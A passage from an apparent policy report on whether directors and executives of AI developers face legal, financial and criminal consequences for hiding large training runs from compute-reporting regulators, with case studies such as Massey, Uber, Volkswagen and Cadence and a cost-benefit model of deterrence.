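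The directors who know most about training runs are usually executives, who also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about an illegal one. An outside director has less to lose from an honest answer but may not know what to ask. A committee can reduce this problem by meeting engineers and auditors without the chief executive present.

### After a warning is in the minutes

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP to sell in Europe. At a safety committee meeting in March, the head of safety says that the engineers finished counting the FLOP in January and that nobody has notified the European Commission. The company secretary records this in the minutes.

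Before the meeting, the outside directors were in much the same position as AmSouth's. The company had broken a reporting law, but the directors had a system in place and had received no warning. After the meeting, they are closer to Boeing's directors after the first crash. They can no longer say they didn't know, and the company still has to give notice even though the two-week deadline has passed.

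Directors don't have to solve the problem perfectly. A few weeks after the McDonald's ruling on officers, the same judge dismissed the claims against the company's directors. They had known about the harassment, but they had hired consultants, introduced new training and fired the head of human resources. The judge considered this a good-faith response, whether or not it worked. The AI developer's directors could respond similarly by ordering the notification, asking why it was late and returning to the subject at the next meeting.

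The company's lawyers might tell the directors that the model falls outside the Act. Delaware law allows directors to rely in good faith on competent experts, and a written opinion from an outside firm would give them strong protection. It would protect them much less if they knew that the lawyers had never seen the engineers' count.

If the directors do nothing, each later meeting makes their position worse. Shareholders can demand the minutes before they sue. Minutes that record a warning in March and no discussion in June or September are about the strongest evidence of conscious disregard that shareholders can normally get. If the directors discuss the warning and decide to stay silent, they are knowingly letting the company break the law, which exposes them to more serious claims.

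Leaving the warning out of the minutes is also risky. In *Marchand*, the minutes showed no discussion of food safety, which helped persuade the court that the board had no system for monitoring it. The head of safety may also have kept notes, and an employee can still go to a regulator.

All this gives some directors a reason to avoid learning about training runs, because a warning creates work and legal risk. The duty to have a monitoring system limits this avoidance, but a board that receives a tidy quarterly report can meet the duty without testing whether the report is complete. One possible answer comes from the CLS Blue Sky Blog article, in which the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that signs of a faulty monitoring system can themselves be red flags, for example when the system's results don't fit with whistleblowers' complaints or regulators' inquiries.

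Directors of an AI developer could make a similar comparison with figures they already have. If research compute spending tripled in a year and the list of models above the thresholds didn't grow, they should ask what the extra chips were used for. The explanation might be innocent, and a court probably wouldn't find bad faith in a failure to ask that one question. But if an engineer had also complained that the list was incomplete, directors who accepted it without checking would have a much harder time defending their good faith.

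## Can directors and executives be made to pay personally?

A director or executive who decides to hide a training run from a regulator can't defend it as a misjudgment, the way directors can when they fail to follow up a warning about an unreported run. Delaware law forbids the people who run a company to break the law on its behalf, however much it would gain, and the company can't excuse them in advance. Yet outside directors almost never pay shareholders with their own money, because companies and insurers pay instead. Insurance can't protect an executive from prison, but the main federal offences cover only some of the ways a company might hide a run.

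### Breaking the law for profit

The Delaware Court of Chancery set out the rule in its 2011 opinion in *Massey Energy*. In April 2010, an explosion at the coal company's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges of wilfully violating safety law and falsifying evidence. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had publicly called it silly to think that regulators knew more about mine safety than he did. Shareholders accused him of deliberately putting production ahead of the law, and the other directors of supervising him only for show.

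The judge, Leo Strine, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The state lets people form companies only for lawful business, so a director who knowingly has a company break the law for profit is disloyal to the company. Directors who dislike a law can lobby against it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to comply.

If an AI developer's executives hid a training run because they expected this to bring in $500 million in early sales and risk a $1 million state fine, that calculation would not be a defence under *Massey*. The rule probably covers foreign law too, since Strine relied partly on a 2004 case about bribes paid for permits in Brazil. Foreign law matters here because the clearest duty to report compute is European.

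Knowing evasion fits this rule more easily than poor monitoring does. In an oversight case like Boeing's, shareholders have to show that directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and they have to show it mostly from things the board didn't do. A decision to withhold a notification is a single act, and the evidence for it could be the engineers' FLOP count, a lawyer's advice to notify, and an email telling staff not to.

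Shareholders would still have to prove what each person knew. Strine thought the Massey claims were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. But he called proving any particular independent director's guilt "at best difficult", because outside directors have less reason than managers to put profit ahead of the law. He wouldn't predict that even Blankenship would be found liable.

Shareholders would also have to show that the company lost money. If a hidden training run led only to a $1 million fine, the suit could cost more than it recovered. A large European fine or the loss of European sales would make the suit worth bringing.

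The Massey claims never went to trial. Another coal company, Alpha, bought Massey in 2011, which ended the shareholders' right to sue on its behalf. The court dismissed their case in 2017 (Justia, *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*). Blankenship had left with about $12 million in severance. A federal jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he served a year in prison.

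### When the threshold is unclear

A company that misreads a reporting law in good faith has not knowingly broken it. Strine said the claims against Massey's directors would fail if they had honestly tried to run the mines lawfully and not succeeded.

People can honestly disagree about whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on a model's main training run and another 2 × 10^24 on earlier runs that contributed something to it. If all the earlier work counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the company must notify the European Commission, but if none of it counts, the model stays below the threshold. An executive who gave the lawyers both figures and accepted their advice that the earlier work didn't count would have a good defence to a shareholder suit, even if the Commission later disagreed. The company might still be fined, because the Commission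 can also punish negligence.

The defence would be much weaker if the executive had told engineers not to write the total down. A court could treat that instruction as evidence that the executive already knew the answer.

### Exculpation, indemnification and insurance

Suppose the European Commission fines a developer $600 million for hiding a training run, and shareholders sue its directors and chief executive on the company's behalf to recover the money. Even if the shareholders win, several protections could keep the defendants from having to pay out of their own savings.

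The first is exculpation, a clause in the company's charter that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. The clause can't cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. It would protect a director who never read the page with the FLOP count, but not one who read it and voted to stay silent. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies extend this protection to senior executives, but not for suits brought on the company's behalf.

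The second is indemnification, the company's promise to cover a director's or executive's legal costs and sometimes damages. Delaware law allows less of it when the company itself suffered the harm.

| | Suit by outsiders, such as investors claiming fraud | Suit on the company's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Legal costs | The company may pay if the person acted in good faith | The company may pay if the person acted in good faith, but generally not after a court finds the person liable |
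| Settlement or damages | The company may pay if the person acted in good faith | The company may not pay |

Companies usually advance a director's or executive's legal fees during a case and require them to repay the money if it turns out that the company wasn't allowed to cover the fees. Massey's lawyers tried to get broader protection for its directors in the merger with Alpha. Their first draft would arguably have made Alpha cover even wilful misconduct. Alpha's chief executive called the provision "obnoxious", and Massey agreed to narrow it.

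Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of the personal liability that remains. It can pay a settlement that the law forbids the company to pay, and many companies buy extra cover reserved for individuals, often called Side A. Policies exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion usually applies only once a final judgment establishes the wrongdoing. Policies also commonly treat each person's knowledge separately, so a chief executive's guilt doesn't leave an innocent director uninsured.

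The case of David Murdock, who ran the fruit company Dole, shows how narrow the exclusion can be. A Delaware judge found in 2015 that he had cheated shareholders when he bought them out. Murdock settled before the court entered a final judgment, and in 2021 Delaware's Supreme Court made one of his insurers contribute to the settlement. California forbids insurers to cover wilful acts, but the court applied Delaware law even though Dole had its headquarters in California. Many AI developers are also based in California and incorporated in Delaware.

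These rules give both sides a strong reason to settle. If the court finds that the AI developer's chief executive knowingly broke the law, the insurer can refuse to pay, the company can't pay instead, and the chief executive may owe more than he or she owns. If the shareholders can't prove that the executive knew, they may get nothing. If they settle for $100 million from the insurers and their lawyers receive a quarter of it, the company recovers $75 million of its $600 million fine, and the individual defendants pay nothing.

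### How often directors have paid

The most thorough count of personal payments is now 20 years old. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, looked for every case since 1980 in which outside directors of an American public company had paid damages or legal costs themselves. They also interviewed senior lawyers at 91 firms and executives at 15 insurers and insurance brokers, because court records rarely show who funded a settlement.

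Researchers found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors paid personally, while investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004. Ten of the 13 cases involved failures of oversight. Directors paid after a trial in only one, the *Van Gorkom* case of 1985, and the other payments were settlements or legal costs. Outside directors lost only one securities trial, over fraud at the disk-drive maker MiniScribe, and there an investment bank paid on behalf of the director who had founded the bank.

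The largest payments followed the collapses of WorldCom and Enron. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million to investors and $1.5 million to settle a Department of Labor suit. Black and his co-authors say there was no evidence that any of them knew of the fraud. Under an earlier version of the WorldCom deal, the directors would have paid about 20% of their combined net worth, excluding their main homes, according to Ericson, Kee and colleagues. The pension fund leading that case wanted to send a message to other boards. In the Enron case, insurers paid $155 million, far more than the directors did, according to Stanford Law School's *Outside Directors' Liability*.

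Black and colleagues concluded that a well-insured outside director runs a serious risk of paying personally only in a "perfect storm". The company has to be insolvent, with likely damages above its insurance limit. Investors need either a large claim over a prospectus or an unusually strong fraud claim. The people most at fault also have to be rich enough to be worth pursuing. The researchers described a second danger, in which a bankrupt company has too little insurance and its directors settle a weak case because they can't afford to defend it.

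A large AI developer is far from meeting these conditions while investors are eager to fund it. But one with hundreds of billions of dollars in purchase commitments could become insolvent if its revenue fell, and the discovery of a hidden run would then be much more dangerous for its directors. A small developer with a cheap insurance policy could get into the second kind of trouble sooner.

The study leaves out insider trading and doesn't measure the risk to executives, who know more and have more to gain from wrongdoing. It sets aside, for example, the founder of Symbol Technologies, who had been chief executive during part of an alleged fraud and paid $4 million in a 2004 settlement. It also covers only U.S. public companies, although *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, a comparison of several countries, found that personal payments were rare elsewhere too.

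More recent settlements have been much larger, but insurers still pay them. Boeing's insurers funded the $237.5 million settlement of the 737 MAX oversight suit in 2021. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, but the company agreed to appoint another director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

### The case against Meta's directors

The suit against the leaders of Meta, Facebook's parent, came closer to a judgment. Shareholders alleged that the leaders failed to stop privacy violations exposed by the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and agreed to a $5 billion federal fine partly to shield Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The shareholders wanted the defendants to repay the company roughly $8 billion, according to Outlook Business. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes the suit as the first Caremark claim to reach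 trial. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear.

The court approved the $190 million settlement, about 2.4% of the claim, in April 2026. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the money came from insurance and that the shareholders' lawyers would seek up to 30% of it plus $4.8 million in expenses. If they received all of that, Meta kept about $128 million. Meta also agreed to a code of conduct for directors on conflicts of interest and legal compliance (Insurance Journal, 2025) and to changes in its rules on insider trading and whistleblowing.

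The settlement left the main legal question open because the judge never decided whether the defendants had done anything wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) notes that no shareholder had ever won a claim that directors exercised no oversight at all. But $190 million is a large sum for insurers, who can raise a company's premiums or ask harder questions before renewing its policy. An insurer that asked a developer to list its largest training runs would be another financial observer with a reason to care about the answer.

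### Getting a suit started

Most suits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf fail long before settlement talks. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders who want to bypass the board must give specific reasons why at least half the directors couldn't judge the matter fairly, for example because they face a substantial risk of liability themselves.

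This demand requirement can protect a chief executive who hides a run from the board. Anthropic has seven directors, so shareholders would have to disqualify four. If the outside directors knew nothing, they would face little risk of liability and could probably decide whether to sue the chief executive. They might have good business reasons not to. Strine pointed out in *Massey* that a company that proves its own managers broke the law could expose itself to larger fines and damages.

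Shareholders looking for evidence can ask to inspect company records if they have a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. Delaware narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders can still generally get formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors received, but they are much less likely to get emails. In a case of knowing evasion, the most important record could well be an email from an engineer to the chief executive. A court can order the company to hand over specific further records, but only if shareholders show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

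Texas and Nevada protect directors and executives even more. Under a 2025 Texas law, a listed company can require shareholders to hold as much as 3% of its shares before they sue on its behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion. Nevada frees directors and executives from damages unless shareholders prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Texas's law has a similar test for directors and executives of listed companies.

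Neither Delaware nor Nevada excuses knowing evasion, so in practice they differ in who can sue and how plaintiffs can get evidence. Some scholars think Nevada is more lenient than this. *What Vice Chancellor Strine Got Wrong In Massey Energy Co*, a post by the law firm Allen Matkins, quotes an essay in which the law professor William Moon calls Nevada and the Cayman Islands "corporate lawbreaking havens", though the post also questions Strine's account of Delaware law.

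The law of the state where a company is incorporated usually governs these suits, wherever it has its offices.

| Company | State of incorporation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation |
| OpenAI | Delaware, as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit |
| Alphabet (Google), Amazon and Nvidia | Delaware |
| Meta | Delaware at the time of the lawsuit; it has considered leaving |
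| Microsoft | Washington |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Texas; xAI itself began as a Nevada company |

Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce this duty. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

### The conviction of Uber's security chief

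Directors and executives can be criminally prosecuted even if they are insured and their company is incorporated in a state with laws friendly to them. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. Obstructing a federal agency's pending proceeding carries the same maximum. Falsifying or destroying records to impede a federal investigation carries up to 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started.

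The conviction of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, is the closest precedent for prosecuting someone who hides a technical fact from a regulator. When he joined Uber in 2015, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating a 2014 theft of drivers' data. He testified to the FTC about Uber's security in November 2016. Ten days later, he learned that hackers had exploited the same weakness and taken records on about 57 million users and drivers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*.

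Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000, ostensibly as a reward for reporting a security flaw, and the hackers falsely stated in signed agreements that they had taken no data. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed the agreements, but kept the breach from Uber's general counsel and the FTC. In 2017 he lied about the breach to a new chief executive, who found out, fired him and disclosed it.

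A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' felony. He faced up to eight years in prison. Anderson reports in the Daily Journal that prosecutors asked for 15 months, but the judge declined because the case was the first of its kind. Sullivan received three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have been required to find that he personally had a duty to tell the FTC. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2025 because Uber had such a duty and he had wilfully caused the company to break it. A manager at an AI developer could be in the same position, since compute laws also place the duty to report on the company. Sullivan asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the jury instructions, and the government opposed his request in its *Brief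 for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026).

The Uber case is only partly comparable to a hidden training run. The FTC was already investigating Uber, whereas a developer that stays silent may not be under investigation. The European Commission isn't a US federal agency, so failing to notify it wouldn't count as obstruction under these American laws. And training a large model is legal, so a manager who hid a run would not be concealing a felony like the hackers'. The risk would rise sharply if a federal agency asked the developer about its models and someone gave a false answer or deleted the cluster's usage records.

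Sentences for deceiving investors can be much harsher. Ramesh Balwani, a former Theranos executive, is serving nearly 13 years for fraud. In October, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Theranos's deception involved enormous losses and risks to patients, so an executive who misled investors about one training run would probably face a shorter sentence. Even so, an executive could risk at least as much by telling the same lie to an investor as to a regulator.

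### Do any AI laws punish individuals?

The compute-based laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois penalize the developer for violations, and none of them fines its directors or managers for a missing report.

Other criminal laws can still apply to false filings. In New York, knowingly filing a false document with a public office is a crime, and it is a felony if the person intends to defraud the state. This could cover someone who signs a false disclosure statement under the RAISE Act, but the statement doesn't currently have to mention compute.

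President Biden's earlier reporting order would have put individuals at greater risk, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows up to a year in prison for wilfully failing to supply information the government requires under it. The FRONTIER Act would restore some of that risk if it passed, because developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, and a false statement to the department could be a federal crime.

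The US federal bank regulator can fine executives personally and ban them from banking. It did both after staff at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, paid $17.5 million in 2020 and accepted a ban. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, agreed to pay $17 million in 2023 and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination by hiding the extent of the problem. She received three years' probation. Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which is closer to AI regulation, a named senior manager can be criminally liable if an online company fails to answer the regulator's demands for information.

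### The director, the chief executive and the manager who signs

Suppose the chief executive of a listed developer orders staff not to notify the European Commission of a model above the threshold. One outside director learns of the order and says nothing. A compliance manager signs a document stating that the company has notified the Commission of every such model.

Shareholders can show that the outside director broke the duty of loyalty if they can prove what he or she knew. Insurance would probably cover a settlement. Black and colleagues regard lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation as the main threats to a director who performs poorly. Signing a prospectus carries more risk, because buyers can sue every director over a material error in it. A director who knew about the run could hardly use the due diligence defence. Prosecutors would be unlikely to charge a director who stayed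 silent and took no part in the deception.

The chief executive is much more exposed. He or she made the decision, probably gains most from an early release, and personally certifies the company's reports to investors. Exculpation does not protect him or her in a suit on the company's behalf over acts as an executive. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also seek personal fines and a ban from running listed companies, and its settlements usually forbid the person to recover the fine from an insurer. A founder with billions of dollars in shares is worth suing for more than the insurance covers. But a chief executive can give the order in conversation and leave other people to write the documents. Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, although Sullivan had told him about the hackers' agreement.

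The manager may have the least money and protection. Exculpation covers only directors and certain senior officers, insurance policies may cover other employees only in some kinds of case, and the company can often choose whether to pay an employee's legal costs. Signing a false statement is a crime only if the manager knew it was false, so a manager who honestly relied on the engineers' figures has not committed the offence. An order from the chief executive is no defence for a manager who knew the truth. The company has a reason to help prosecutors. Uber avoided prosecution in 2022 by admitting the cover-up and agreeing to cooperate in the case against Sullivan, and a lawyer who had worked for him testified under immunity.

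## Do these risks deter companies from breaking rules on purpose?

Prison, lawsuits and fines discourage a company from hiding a training run only if its managers think someone might find out. Nobody can yet measure how well these risks deter companies from breaking compute-reporting rules, because the laws are too new, but a simple calculation shows which risks matter most. In other fields, companies with public shareholders, auditors and boards have knowingly broken rules on car emissions and technology exports.

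### When does evasion pay?

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a decision about costs and benefits. Adapted to a company that might hide a training run, his model implies that evasion pays if:

B > p × (F + S + L + P)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B, benefit | The extra profit from not reporting, for example from releasing a model sooner |
| p, chance of detection | The chance that someone finds the run and the authorities can prove the breach |
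| F, fines | What regulators and courts make the company pay |
| S, investor suits | Settlements and legal fees beyond what insurance covers |
| L, lost business | Profit lost because customers leave, regulators restrict a model, or lenders ask for worse terms |
| P, personal sanctions | Executives' fines, legal costs and lost careers, as far as anyone can put a price on them |

The break-even chance of detection is the benefit divided by the total in brackets. If managers believe the real chance is lower, evasion looks profitable.

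Suppose a listed developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a private one has $1 billion. Reporting a run costs almost nothing in itself, so the benefit of hiding it comes from avoiding what might follow, such as an inquiry that delays the model. Assume this benefit is worth $100 million to the listed developer and $20 million to the private one. The private developer gains more relative to its revenue because it needs the model to attract new investors.

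The example uses the maximum fines, which are 3% of turnover in Europe and $1 million for a first violation under the state laws. The other costs are assumptions. Lost business is 1% of annual revenue. The listed developer settles with investors for $40 million, a twentieth of the most that investors could seek in the earlier example of a listed developer. The private developer settles for $5 million. Personal sanctions come to $10 million for the listed developer and $2 million for the private one. The table shows amounts in millions of dollars.

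| | Listed, European law | Listed, state law | Private, European law | Private, state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Fines | 600 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Investor suits | 40 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Lost business | 200 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Personal sanctions | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total cost if caught** | **850** | **251** | **47** | **18** |
| **Break-even chance of detection** | **12%** | **40%** | **43%** | **None: evasion pays even if detection is certain** |

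Under European law, the fine makes up most of the cost for both companies. Under state law, the largest cost is lost business. Without lost business, getting caught would cost the listed developer only $51 million, so hiding the run would be profitable even if detection were certain. Investor suits matter less than their reputation suggests, since doubling their cost lowers the listed developer's break-even point under European law only from 11.8% to 11.2%.

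The chance of detection matters most because it multiplies every other part of the expected cost. At a 5% chance, the listed developer's expected cost under European law is about $43 million, less than half the benefit, but at 20% it rises to $170 million. Managers may also expect a fine well below the maximum. If they expect a tenth of the maximum, the listed developer would break even at a 32% chance of detection instead of 12%, and the private developer would break even only if detection were certain.

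Deterrence also depends heavily on how much a company would gain by breaking the rules. If notifying the European Commission caused no delay, a company would gain almost nothing by staying silent, and even a small risk would deter it. This may be the best reason to expect most developers to comply today. Rahman thinks the downsides of evading regulation currently make it unattractive, but that developers might accept those downsides if rules started to hold them back.

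Financial observers do little to raise the chance of detection at a company with a large research budget, but cloud providers could do more. Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* that it is probably practical to detect developers that divide up or alter their work to avoid regulation, using information cloud providers could realistically have. A provider would still need a reason to look, and a developer that trains on its own chips has no outside provider.

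Rahman points out that the risk of discovery grows the longer a secret operation lasts. If there were a 2% chance each month that an employee would report a hidden run, the total chance would pass the listed developer's 12% after seven months and reach 38% after two years. Even if the training took only three months, the risk would continue afterward because the people who worked on it would know about it for the rest of their careers.

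### How much do markets punish misconduct?

The lost-business term is the hardest to estimate, but economists have tried to infer it from share prices. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. They added up how far each company's shares fell, relative to the market, on days when news of its case came out. On average, companies lost 38% of their value.

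The researchers attributed about a quarter of this loss to investors correcting for the false figures, 9% to the expected cost of fines and lawsuits, and the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation. Lost reputation here means that customers, suppliers and investors would offer the company worse terms in future. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per company.

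The reputational loss in this study is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes any error in estimating them. Karpoff and colleagues argue that their method is more likely to understate this loss than overstate it, partly because the companies that did worst often left the stock exchange before their cases ended.

A British study avoids some of these problems. In the United States, news of a case can come out gradually over several years, but between 2001 and 2011 British financial regulators normally made one announcement, at the end, which included the fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that reputational losses were nearly nine times as large as the fines, but only where a company had harmed its customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders who did no business with the company,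 as in money-laundering cases, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

Pollution usually harms outsiders too. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares fell by roughly as much as the legal penalties cost them, leaving little or no loss to attribute to reputation. The study used 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 but had documented fines for only 148, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with the original data and then with newer cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

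An unreported training run looks more like pollution than false accounting. It puts mainly the public at risk, while customers may get a better model sooner and investors may make money from it. In the example above, this would reduce lost business to almost nothing, and state law would then deter neither company.

The market might react more strongly for two reasons. AI developers ask businesses to trust them with confidential data and important work, so a customer might reasonably wonder what else the company had hidden. And a developer that had lied to investors or customers about the run would have harmed people it does business with, as the companies in the accounting cases did. The damage to a developer's reputation from a hidden run therefore depends heavily on what it told its customers and investors about the run.

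If markets don't punish a wrong, fines have to provide more of the deterrence. Under the standard economic rule, as Wehrly explains it, the expected total penalty, legal and reputational together, should equal the harm to society. *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a VoxEU article by the researchers behind the British study, argues that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against outsiders than for wrongs against customers. The state AI laws instead set a small fine for a wrong against outsiders.

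### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the German carmaker Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars fully controlled their pollution only during a test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

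Volkswagen had public shareholders, a large audit firm (PwC) and a 20-member supervisory board that appointed and oversaw its managers. Employee representatives held half the board seats. The Porsche and Piëch families controlled just over half the shareholder votes, and the state of Lower Saxony had another 20%.

Volkswagen's investors, auditors and board did not expose its emissions fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of several diesel cars on the road, using a grant of less than $100,000 from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. In May 2014, they reported that two of the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but did not name the manufacturer. California's air regulator then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year and tested its cars again. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the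 regulator about the software Volkswagen used to cheat the laboratory tests. The company formally admitted the cheating two weeks later, after regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

Financial observers seem to have noticed very little. PwC approved the 2014 accounts, and Volkswagen's preference shares peaked in spring 2015, almost a year after the university's report. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board until April 2015, later told prosecutors that he had warned senior board members about the problem early that year, which they denied.

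Volkswagen's preference shares fell by about a third in the two trading days after the American announcement, but had regained their earlier price by the start of 2018. The company has spent more than €30 billion on fines, compensation, repairs and legal costs. In the US, it agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back cars and compensating their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to crimes there and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Yet the group sold more vehicles in 2016 than any other carmaker. It lost money mainly through the legal system, which is consistent with the pollution studies, although many of the claims came from customers who believed they had bought clean cars.

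The law already allowed a fine of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the first American notice. But Volkswagen said in 2016 that it had not warned investors earlier partly because of how regulators had treated other carmakers. The largest fine it knew of was $100 million for about 1.1 million cars, or $91 each. At that rate, Volkswagen would have owed about $44 million, roughly 1/400 of the maximum.

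This advice suggests that managers estimate a fine from past cases rather than from the legal maximum. It doesn't explain why Volkswagen's engineers cheated, because the company received it in August 2015, years after they designed the software. AI developers have hardly any past cases to go by, so the first few fines could strongly influence what other developers expect to pay if they break the rules.

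Several people went to prison. An American court sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former managers and engineers and gave two of them prison sentences of up to four and a half years. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days of the announcement and has denied wrongdoing. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany rarely extradites its citizens outside the EU. His German trial began in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. In 2021, he agreed to pay Volkswagen €11.2 million, and insurers agreed to pay €270 million.

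Volkswagen broke emissions rules for years despite its board, its auditor and the risk of a fine of up to $18 billion. An AI developer would be harder to catch in one way, because outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself, whereas anyone could buy a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust.

### Cadence and its Chinese customer

Export controls on technology are closer to AI regulation, and they often involve the same chips. Cadence, a listed Californian company, makes software for designing chips. In July 2025, it agreed to plead guilty to selling its products to China's National University of Defense Technology without a licence. The US government had restricted sales to the university in February 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

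The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California says in its announcement, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, that Cadence's export control officer emailed staff about the new restriction on the day it took effect. Employees of the Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under another name and hid this from the compliance staff. A few months later, the head of sales in China warned colleagues that the subject was "too sensitive". The sales staff earned commission, so they had a personal reason to continue even if the company stood to lose.

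Cadence's American lawyers spotted warning signs in September 2020 and ended sales to the customer, according to *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, by Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick. But Cadence then let the customer transfer its contracts to a related company, although senior executives described the two as effectively the same in messages to each other. Cadence did not report itself to the government. Neither the prosecutors nor Duffy and colleagues mention any warning from Cadence's auditor, shareholders or directors.

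Cadence paid $140.6 million, about three times the $45.3 million in revenue from the sales the authorities counted. The break-even chance of detection would have been 32% if that revenue had been pure profit, or 26% with an 80% profit margin. Duffy and colleagues think prosecutors would probably not have demanded a guilty plea if Cadence had come forward, so its managers also had to decide whether to report the breach after they found it. Cadence dismissed some of the employees involved, but the lawyers found no public charges against any of them.

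Investors hardly seemed to mind the settlement. SiliconANGLE's *Cadence settles with US government over export violation, agreeing to $140.6M penalty* (2025) reports that Cadence disclosed it in a filing on July 28. Cadence's shares rose 7% that evening, according to Reuters. The company had raised its sales forecast the same day, after the US lifted a separate set of restrictions on exports to China, so the rise doesn't show how investors judged the plea by itself. But analysts quoted by Sherwood News thought Cadence's troubles in China were probably over, partly because it had settled the case. A weak market reaction would fit the British study's findings, because the harm was to national security and not to customers.

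### The charges over Super Micro's servers

Investors reacted very differently to a case involving Super Micro, a listed Californian company that builds servers containing Nvidia's AI chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China without licences. One was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, senior executive and director of the company. The other two were a manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself, and they allege that the defendants misled its compliance staff. They also allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of the scheme. None of the defendants' alleged conduct has the standing of the facts that Cadence admitted.

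Financial observers had raised concerns about Super Micro well before the charges. In August 2024, Hindenburg Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), alleged that the company had accounting problems and had failed to control its exports, particularly to Russia. In October 2024, the company's auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned, saying it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it. The shares fell by about a third that day. A special committee set up by the board then investigated and reported no evidence of misconduct by management.

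In public, the auditor complained about the company's governance and financial reporting but did not accuse anyone of diverting servers. The board also had reason to be careful about Liaw, who had left the company in 2018 amid an investigation of its accounts and rejoined the board in 2023. An auditor or short seller can evidently sense that something is wrong at a company without finding the offence that prosecutors later allege.

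Super Micro's shares again fell by about a third after the charges. This doesn't necessarily contradict the studies of harm to outsiders. The alleged sales were worth more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and investors may also have feared charges against the company or trouble with Nvidia, its most important supplier. An AI developer's shares might fall as sharply if a hidden run threatened its supply of chips or its access to Europe, but probably not if the only consequence were a $1 million fine.

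### Deterred violations leave no trace

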